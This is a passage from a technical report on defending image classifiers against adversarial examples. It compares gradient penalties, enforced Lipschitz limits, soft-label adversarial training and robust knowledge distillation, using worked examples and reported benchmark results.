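ReLU's slope jumps from 0 for negative inputs to 1 for positive ones. For example, a unit that computes ReLU(100($x$ − 1.01)) has a slope of 0 at a training point $x = 1$, so it adds nothing to the penalty there, even though its slope is 100 at $x = 1.02$. With GELU, the slope at $x = 1$ is −8.3, so the penalty reflects the steep region nearby.

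The jump also removes gradient information used in training. Changing the unit's bias moves the point where the slope jumps, but the slope at $x = 1$ stays at 0 until the jump reaches that point. The derivative of the penalty with respect to the bias is therefore zero, and the gradient doesn't indicate which way to move the jump. With a smooth activation, a small change in the bias changes the slope. Adversarial training is less sensitive to this problem because it evaluates the loss at the perturbed image.

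Smooth activations aren't always necessary. The penalty improved the robustness of Finlay and Oberman's CIFAR-10 networks, which used ReLU. Their finite-difference step may have helped by crossing some of the jumps in the gradient, but the dataset, network and penalty strength also differed. Even with smooth activations, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues needed an adaptive optimiser and a very low initial learning rate to keep training from collapsing.

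### Enforced Lipschitz limits

A gradient penalty discourages steep slopes at training images but guarantees nothing elsewhere. Other methods limit how steep a network can be anywhere. The developer can then compute the guaranteed distance introduced at the start of the report by dividing the logit margin by the fastest rate at which the margin can change. According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), that rate is at most $\sqrt{2}\,L$ if the logits have a Lipschitz constant of at most $L$ in the Euclidean norm. For the cat photograph, whose margin is 2, a network with $L = 1$ would guarantee a distance of 1.41. The developer can compute this by running the network once, without an attack.

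A developer can obtain $L$ by limiting how much each layer stretches distances and multiplying the limits. The product is often far too high, because the direction one layer stretches most may not be the one the next layer stretches most. Ten layers with a limit of 2 each give a bound of 1,024, even if the network never amplifies a change that much.

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, limited the weights after every training step. On CIFAR-10, a simple network with a Lipschitz bound of 15.2 had the same clean accuracy, about 45%, as an ordinary one with a bound of 7,618.8, and it stayed accurate under larger Euclidean attacks. The two networks also used different optimisers, so the weight limit may not explain the whole difference.

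The loss of accuracy was much larger for a language model with 145 million parameters. With a bound of 10, it predicted 21.2% of next tokens correctly, compared with 39.4% for the unconstrained baseline. Matching the baseline required a bound of $10^{264}$, which is too large to be a useful guarantee. The model's actual sensitivity was probably far lower, since its largest internal activation was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline.

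Image classifiers designed around the limit have scaled better. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained networks with one to two billion parameters, using layers that preserve distances and so keep the product bound tight. On ImageNet, they report up to 8% higher certified accuracy (the share of images with a correct and guaranteed prediction) than earlier Lipschitz networks at a Euclidean distance of 1.

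Enforcing a limit on the slopes of a network's logits also makes the training temperature a useful control, because the network can't offset a higher temperature by enlarging its logits and their slopes together, as an ordinary network can in defensive distillation. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) uses the temperature to choose a balance between accuracy and robustness.

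### Choosing a method

The cost and accuracy figures for the penalty and adversarial training come from the Swin-B experiments.

| Method | Training cost relative to ordinary training | What it limits | Effect on clean accuracy | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing or mixup | About the same | Confidence; slopes only indirectly | Often a small gain | Almost none under strong attacks |
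| Gradient penalty | 2.5 times | Loss gradient at training images | −6.4 points | 51.58% on ImageNet at 4/255 |
| Adversarial training | 3.9 times | Loss at attacked images | −7.0 points | 56.12% on ImageNet at 4/255 |
| Enforced Lipschitz limit | Depends on the method | Slopes everywhere | Can be a large loss | Guaranteed up to a computed distance |

Soft labels are a sensible choice when the aim is better accuracy or calibration and nobody is likely to attack the model. They add almost no computation to training, but they give the developer no direct control over the input gradient.

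A gradient penalty makes sense when the budget is small, the network has smooth activations and adversarial training would take too long. At 1/255 and 2/255 on ImageNet, it came within about one point of adversarial training, although the adversarially trained network had been trained for a budget of 4/255. For larger budgets, adversarial training is the better choice if the developer has the resources for it. An enforced Lipschitz limit is worth the loss of accuracy when the application needs a guarantee for each prediction, provided that the guaranteed distances are large enough to matter.

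## Soft targets in adversarial training and from robust teachers

Soft labels have improved robustness under strong attacks when the network also trains on adversarial examples or when the labels come from a robust teacher. In adversarial training, they typically raise robust accuracy by one or two points over hard labels. A robust teacher can pass on most of its robustness to a student trained only on clean images, but this often fails.

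### Robust overfitting

Adversarial training often leads to robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images peaks partway through training and then falls, while robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising. Wu, Wang and Chen (2024), in *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training*, trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with a maximum-norm perturbation budget of 8/255. Between the best checkpoint and the last, its accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 48.81% to 43.19%, while its clean accuracy rose from 82.52% to 83.77%. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, tested budgets from 2/255 to 8/255 and found that smaller budgets cause less robust overfitting.

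A developer can avoid the decline by keeping the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy on validation images. A fair test of soft labels therefore compares the best checkpoints as well as the last ones.

### Why a hard label suits an attacked image badly

An attacked image keeps the label of the clean image, although the attack has made it look more like another class to the network. Suppose that one feature averages 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1 in each class, and that the classes are equally common. A clean image with a feature value of 1 is a cat with probability 0.88. An attacker with a budget of 0.5 lowers the value for every cat and raises it for every dog, so the averages become 0.5 and −0.5. A cat image that started at 1 now has a value of 0.5, and only 62% of the attacked images with that value are cats, but its hard label still gives cat a probability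 of 1.

A network trained on hard labels with unlimited data would learn the correct probability of 0.62, because 38% of the attacked images at that point would be labelled "dog". With limited data, a large network can memorise each label instead. A soft target of 0.62 prevents the network from lowering its loss by memorising the hard label, but nobody knows the correct probabilities for real photographs, so each method has to estimate them.

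Wu and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks were less confident than ordinary networks when they were wrong, and that their output probabilities changed much less under attack. But those networks had learned from adversarial examples with hard labels, so their low confidence may be a result of robustness and not a cause.

### Targets from the network's own average

Annealing self-distillation rectification (ADR), the method that Wu and colleagues propose, takes its soft labels from a running average of the network being trained:

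1. Keep a second copy of the network as the teacher. After each training step, set its weights to 99.5% of their old values plus 0.5% of the student's.
2. Run the teacher on the clean image and divide its logits by a temperature, which falls from 2.5 to 2 during training on CIFAR-10.
3. Mix the teacher's probabilities with the hard label. The teacher's weight λ rises from 0.7 to 0.95 as it improves.
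4. If the teacher prefers a wrong class, reduce λ by the difference between that class's probability and the correct one's.
5. Use the resulting target both to generate the adversarial example and to train the student on it.

For example, suppose λ is 0.9 and the teacher gives a cat photograph probabilities of 0.3 for cat, 0.5 for dog and 0.2 for lorry. Without the fourth step, the target would be 0.37 for cat and 0.45 for dog. Reducing λ to 0.7 changes these to 0.51 and 0.35, so the correct class has the highest probability.

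The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack for the 18-layer network.

| Dataset | Hard labels, best | Hard labels, last | ADR, best | ADR, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 48.81% | 43.19% | 50.38% | 47.18% |
| CIFAR-100 | 24.95% | 19.66% | 26.87% | 24.23% |
| TinyImageNet | 18.06% | 15.86% | 19.46% | 18.83% |

ADR helps mostly by reducing the loss of robustness late in training. On CIFAR-10, it raises robust accuracy by 4.0 points at the last checkpoint but by only 1.6 at the best one. Even with hard labels, keeping the best checkpoint instead of the last gains 5.6 points.

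Label smoothing produces much of the gain at the best checkpoint, even without the teacher's information about each image. When Wu and colleagues used label smoothing instead of the teacher's probabilities, the best setting reached 49.8% on CIFAR-10, compared with 50.4% for ADR in the same search. Softness alone may therefore account for about one point of the gain and the teacher's information for about half a point, though differences this small could change with another training run.

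ADR also helps less when other methods already regularise the network. With a larger network, Wu and colleagues combined weight averaging with adversarial weight perturbation, which disturbs the weights as well as the images during training. Adding ADR to this combination raised robust accuracy by 0.25 points on CIFAR-10, 0.87 on CIFAR-100 and 0.11 on TinyImageNet, but lowered clean accuracy by 0.9 to 1.9 points. They hadn't tuned ADR for this network.

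The robustness doesn't appear to come from gradient masking. AutoAttack includes a gradient-free attack, accuracy fell to zero as the attack budget grew, and using more than 16 PGD steps barely changed the result. ADR also reduced the input gradient of the loss around a few sample images, which is weaker evidence.

### Soft labels from a teacher that isn't robust

The teacher doesn't have to be robust if the student trains on adversarial examples. *LTD* (Chen and Lee, 2021) introduced low-temperature distillation, in which an ordinary network supplies the soft labels. The student learns through TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalizes differences between predictions on clean and attacked images. The soft label replaces the hard one in the loss on clean images.

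Unlike defensive distillation, the method applies the temperature only to the teacher. If the teacher's logits are 15, 9 and −3 and its temperature is 5, a student that matches the targets learns logit differences one-fifth as large as the teacher's. The student uses a temperature of 1 in both training and deployment, so moving to deployment doesn't enlarge the logits and saturate the softmax.

The table shows how the teacher's temperature affected a wide 34-layer network on CIFAR-10.

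| Targets | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| Teacher, temperature 1 | 84.51% | 54.38% |
| Teacher, temperature 5 | 86.20% | 55.09% |
| Teacher, temperature 10 | 84.72% | 53.56% |
| Teacher, temperature 12 | 77.45% | 43.85% |
| Teacher, temperature 15 | 94.72% | 0% |

Soft labels at temperature 5 appear to add 2.0 points of robust accuracy. But the gain is already 1.3 points at temperature 1, where an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's outputs are almost one-hot. The hard-label figures are identical to those on a public leaderboard, so Chen and Lee probably didn't retrain the hard-label network, and other differences in training could explain part of the gain.

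Targets that are too soft can cancel the effect of adversarial training. At temperature 15, the student has the clean accuracy of an ordinary network and no robustness. Chen and Lee report that its robust accuracy was nearly 100% during training, which they attribute to gradient masking.

### A smoother loss with respect to the weights

The 2025 theorem in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* limits how fast the adversarial loss can change with the network's weights, not with its input. If each logit changes by at most $L$ per unit of change in the weights, the Lipschitz constant of the adversarial loss is

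$$A = 2L\sum_{k \in S_+} q_k$$

where $q_k$ is the target probability of class $k$ and $S_+$ contains the classes whose predicted probability rises. With a hard label, the sum can be 1. With a soft label that gives every class some probability, it must be lower, because the predicted probabilities can't all rise at once.

The guaranteed improvement can be small. With ten classes and label smoothing at ε = 0.1, each wrong class has a target of 0.01. In the worst case, only one wrong class's probability falls, so the sum is 0.99 and the constant drops by 1%.

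The paper's experiments show a much larger effect. They use sparse attacks, which can change only a few pixels (20 in the CIFAR-10 tests) but by any amount. To save time, the researchers trained a network on adversarial examples from a one-step attack. It learned to resist that attack but had 0% accuracy under stronger ones, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. Adding a loss on clean images raised accuracy under the stronger attacks to only 2.6%. Self-adaptive training, which uses a running average of the network's past predictions as soft labels, raised it to 29.3%.

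Training with soft labels, random noise and a loss on clean images reached 63.0% in 50 minutes, compared with 65.5% after more than five hours of training with a 20-step attack. Self-adaptive training also weights examples by the network's confidence, so these results don't isolate the effect of the soft labels.

### Features that classes share

Wei and colleagues offer a different explanation for the benefit of soft labels. A feature that detects wheels helps a network tell a car from a frog, but it also raises the lorry logit, because lorries have wheels too. With a hard label, any probability for "lorry" on a picture of a car adds to the loss. Once the training loss is low, the network can reduce it further by relying less on wheels and more on features found only in cars. A soft label that leaves some probability for "lorry" reduces the pressure to rely less on shared features such as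 wheels.

To test the idea, they multiplied each feature in the last layer by its weight in a class's logit and averaged the results over attacked test images of that class. They measured how similar these averages were between classes. In a 200-epoch run with hard labels, the similarity rose until epoch 108, when the network was most robust, and fell during robust overfitting. With knowledge distillation, the similarity was nearly the same at the best and last checkpoints.

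The pattern fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because memorising the training images could reduce both robustness and the use of shared features. The explanation also implies that a teacher's probabilities should help more than uniform smoothing, which gives every wrong class the same probability. ADR does have an advantage over label smoothing, but it is small.

### Hard examples

The benefit of soft labels may depend more on which images get them than on which wrong classes receive the probability. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by how often a network misclassified them during training. An adversarially trained network could reach up to 100% robust accuracy on the 5,000 hardest images if they were in its training set, because it had memorised them, but 0% if they weren't. A network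 that hadn't trained on the easiest 5,000 still did well on them.

Removing the 10,000 hardest images, 20% of the training data, raised robust accuracy on the test set from 51.80% to 53.36% but lowered clean accuracy from 87.19% to 84.70%. Lee and colleagues therefore keep these images and give them softer labels. The target for the correct class is 1 for the easiest image and falls in proportion to difficulty, reaching its lowest value for the hardest image. The remaining probability is split equally among the wrong classes.

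They compared this with uniform smoothing of the same average strength. The table gives accuracy at a budget of 8/255 under Adaptive Auto Attack, a strong attack that adapts its starting points.

| Dataset | Hard labels | Hardest 10% removed | Uniform smoothing | Smoothing by difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 51.80% | 52.56% | 51.99% | 54.03% |
| CIFAR-100 | 27.36% | 28.05% | 27.67% | 29.33% |
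| SVHN | 35.20% | 40.87% | 38.44% | 42.01% |
| STL-10 | 33.12% | 33.15% | 32.05% | 34.75% |

Uniform smoothing made little difference except on SVHN. Smoothing by difficulty added 1.6 to 6.8 points, although its targets contain no information about which classes look alike. This weakens the case that soft labels work mainly by preserving shared features.

Wu and colleagues gained about one point from uniform smoothing on CIFAR-10, whereas Lee and colleagues gained only 0.2. One possible reason is that Lee and colleagues began smoothing only after 90 epochs. They also tied the smoothing strength to the average of the difficulty-based labels, while Wu and colleagues searched for the best value.

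The SVHN results show why evaluating robustness still requires a strong attack. Under PGD, smoothing by difficulty appeared to raise robust accuracy from 52.88% to 76.53%, a gain of almost 24 points. Under Adaptive Auto Attack, the gain was less than 7 points, so most of the improvement measured with PGD was illusory.

### Robustness through clean images

In *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2020) asked whether a student could inherit robustness without seeing adversarial examples. They trained a teacher adversarially, then trained a student on the teacher's probabilities for clean CIFAR-10 images, with no hard-label loss.

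They also proposed adversarially robust distillation (ARD), in which the attacker first changes the image to maximise the student's hard-label loss. The student then learns to give the attacked image the probabilities that the teacher gives the clean one. A 2021 variant, robust soft label adversarial distillation (RSLAD), also uses the teacher's probabilities, instead of the hard label, to generate the attack.

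The table separates the effect of the targets from that of the training images for one student, MobileNetV2, a small network designed for mobile devices. Both teachers are 18-layer ResNets, and the attack is 20-step PGD.

| Targets | Training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary teacher | Clean | 93.53% | 0% |
| Robust teacher | Clean | 76.86% | 38.21% |
| Hard labels | Adversarial | 80.50% | 46.90% |
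| Robust teacher | Adversarial (ARD) | 79.47% | 50.22% |

Soft labels from an ordinary teacher gave no robustness, so the 38.21% in the second row comes from what the robust teacher had learned. That teacher's robust accuracy was 44.46%. Also training the student on adversarial examples added 12.0 points. When the student already trained on adversarial examples, replacing its hard labels with the teacher's targets added 3.3 points.

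With ARD, the student was more robust than its teacher, but the teacher was weak, since MobileNetV2 did better than it even with adversarial training on hard labels. Goldblum and colleagues didn't test these students with AutoAttack, so their true robust accuracy may be lower than reported.

### When robustness doesn't transfer

Goldblum and colleagues got different results on clean images when they used other teachers. The students in the table are all MobileNetV2 networks trained without a hard-label loss.

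| Dataset and robust teacher | Teacher, clean | Teacher, robust | Student, clean | Student, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 76.54% | 44.46% | 76.86% | 38.21% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 84.41% | 45.75% | 92.49% | 5.46% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet with TRADES | 84.92% | 56.61% | 85.60% | 21.69% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 59.90% | 28.36% | 25.54% | 1.30% |

Shao, Yi and colleagues (2021) concluded in *How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?* that ordinary distillation fails to preserve robustness. Their MobileNetV2 student had a robust accuracy of only 5.97% on CIFAR-10, and a student reached 1.5% on ImageNet.

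The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Shao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 teacher was a WideResNet trained with TRADES, and a similar teacher did much worse than the ResNet18 in the experiments by Goldblum and colleagues. Shao and colleagues also gave the hard label half the weight of the loss and used a temperature of 1. If the teacher then gives a cat image probabilities of 0.6 for cat, 0.3 for dog and 0.1 for lorry, the combined loss is lowest when the student predicts 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05. The type of attack can't explain the difference on CIFAR-10, because both groups used 20-step PGD, though Shao and colleagues tested several budgets.

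Goldblum and colleagues found that a student's robustness fell rapidly as they gave the hard label more weight relative to the robust teacher's targets. On CIFAR-100, a weight of just 5% raised the student's clean accuracy from 25.54% to 75.94% and cut its robust accuracy from 1.30% to 0.02%. The student had little robustness to lose in that case, so the result illustrates the sensitivity but is a poor measure of its size.

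The student of the ordinary adversarially trained WideResNet was eight points more accurate than its teacher on clean CIFAR-10 images, so it can't have copied the teacher's function. It probably went wrong by relying on features that predict the class well but that an attacker can easily change, which adversarial training had taught the teacher to avoid. Another possible cause is that a large teacher fits its training images so closely that its targets on them are almost hard labels. A student that is much more accurate than its robust teacher on clean images may therefore not have inherited the teacher's robustness.

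### Matching the teacher's input gradients

A teacher's outputs at the training images leave the student's slopes free, so Shao and colleagues add the slopes to the targets. Their method, knowledge distillation with input gradient alignment (KDIGA), has four steps:

1. Run the student and the teacher on a clean image and compute the hard-label loss of each.
2. Compute the input gradient of each loss.
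3. Add the Euclidean length of the difference between the two gradients, times a constant, to the ordinary distillation loss.
4. Update the student by double backpropagation, the method used for gradient penalties.

A gradient penalty pulls the student's gradient towards zero, whereas KDIGA pulls it towards the teacher's, in both size and direction.

In the earlier one-dimensional example, the teacher's logit margin was 2 everywhere and the student's was $2 + 3\sin(\pi x)$. At $x = 1$, both models give the correct class a probability of 0.881, but the student's margin has a slope of −9.42. The student's loss gradient is the size of this slope times the residual of 0.119, which is 1.12. The teacher's loss gradient is 0, so KDIGA penalises the student in proportion to the difference of 1.12.

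If both margins were centred on 10 instead of 2, the residual would be 0.000045 and the penalty would shrink to 0.0004, although the slope would be the same. KDIGA therefore constrains the logits' slopes only weakly where the models are very confident. Matching the gradients of the logit margin would avoid this.

The indirect gradient distillation module (IGDM) compares how much the student's and teacher's outputs change between nearby inputs, so training needs only ordinary backpropagation, without derivatives of the input gradients. In the example, moving from $x = 0.9$ to $x = 1.1$ changes the student's margin by −1.85 and the teacher's by 0. Dividing by the distance, 0.2, gives an estimated slope of −9.27 for the student, close to the true −9.42. Each comparison constrains the slope in only one direction.

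KDIGA raised the student's robust accuracy from 5.97% to 17.81% on CIFAR-10 and from 1.5% to 37.5% on ImageNet. The students with and without KDIGA had the same soft targets and the same weight on the hard label, so these gains come from the gradients, not the soft targets. KDIGA takes less compute than ARD because the student needs no adversarial examples. Shao and colleagues couldn't get ARD to converge on ImageNet with their settings.

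On CIFAR-10, however, KDIGA looks weak compared with the results of Goldblum and colleagues. Using the same two architectures and a teacher trained with TRADES, they got 21.69% by distilling without hard labels and 50.42% with ARD. The budgets and training settings may differ, but a developer should try removing the hard-label loss before adding a gradient term.

### Can a student inherit a guarantee?

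Shao and colleagues also prove that a student trained with KDIGA has at least as much certified (guaranteed) robustness as its teacher if the student reduces the training loss to zero and both networks are linear throughout the region that the teacher's guarantee covers. The idea is that a linear function's value and slope at one point determine it everywhere in the region.

Taken literally, no network can meet the loss condition, because the loss includes the hard-label cross-entropy, which finite logits can't reduce to zero. Without that term, the argument works for two classes but not for more, because KDIGA matches only one combination of the logits' gradients. Suppose that teacher and student both give an image probabilities of 0.8 for cat, 0.1 for dog and 0.1 for lorry, and that the cat logit is constant. For each unit of movement in one direction, the logits change as follows:

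| | Dog logit | Lorry logit | Loss gradient | Distance to the boundary in this direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | +1 | +1 | 0.2 | 2.08 |
| Student | +10 | −8 | 0.2 | 0.21 |

The student's outputs and loss gradients match the teacher's exactly, but the student's decision boundary is ten times closer. Matching the input gradient of every logit difference would rule out this case.

Another bound in the same paper, which doesn't require linearity or a perfect student, limits the difference between the student's and teacher's losses on an attacked image. The difference is at most the sum of both clean losses, the perturbation budget times the difference between their input gradients, and the largest error in each network's linear approximation. Small curvature in both networks therefore matters as much as matching gradients. But a bound on the loss doesn't give a distance within which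 the prediction is safe, and the robust accuracies that Shao and colleagues report were measured using attacks. A developer who needs a guarantee has to compute it for the student, for instance from an enforced Lipschitz limit.
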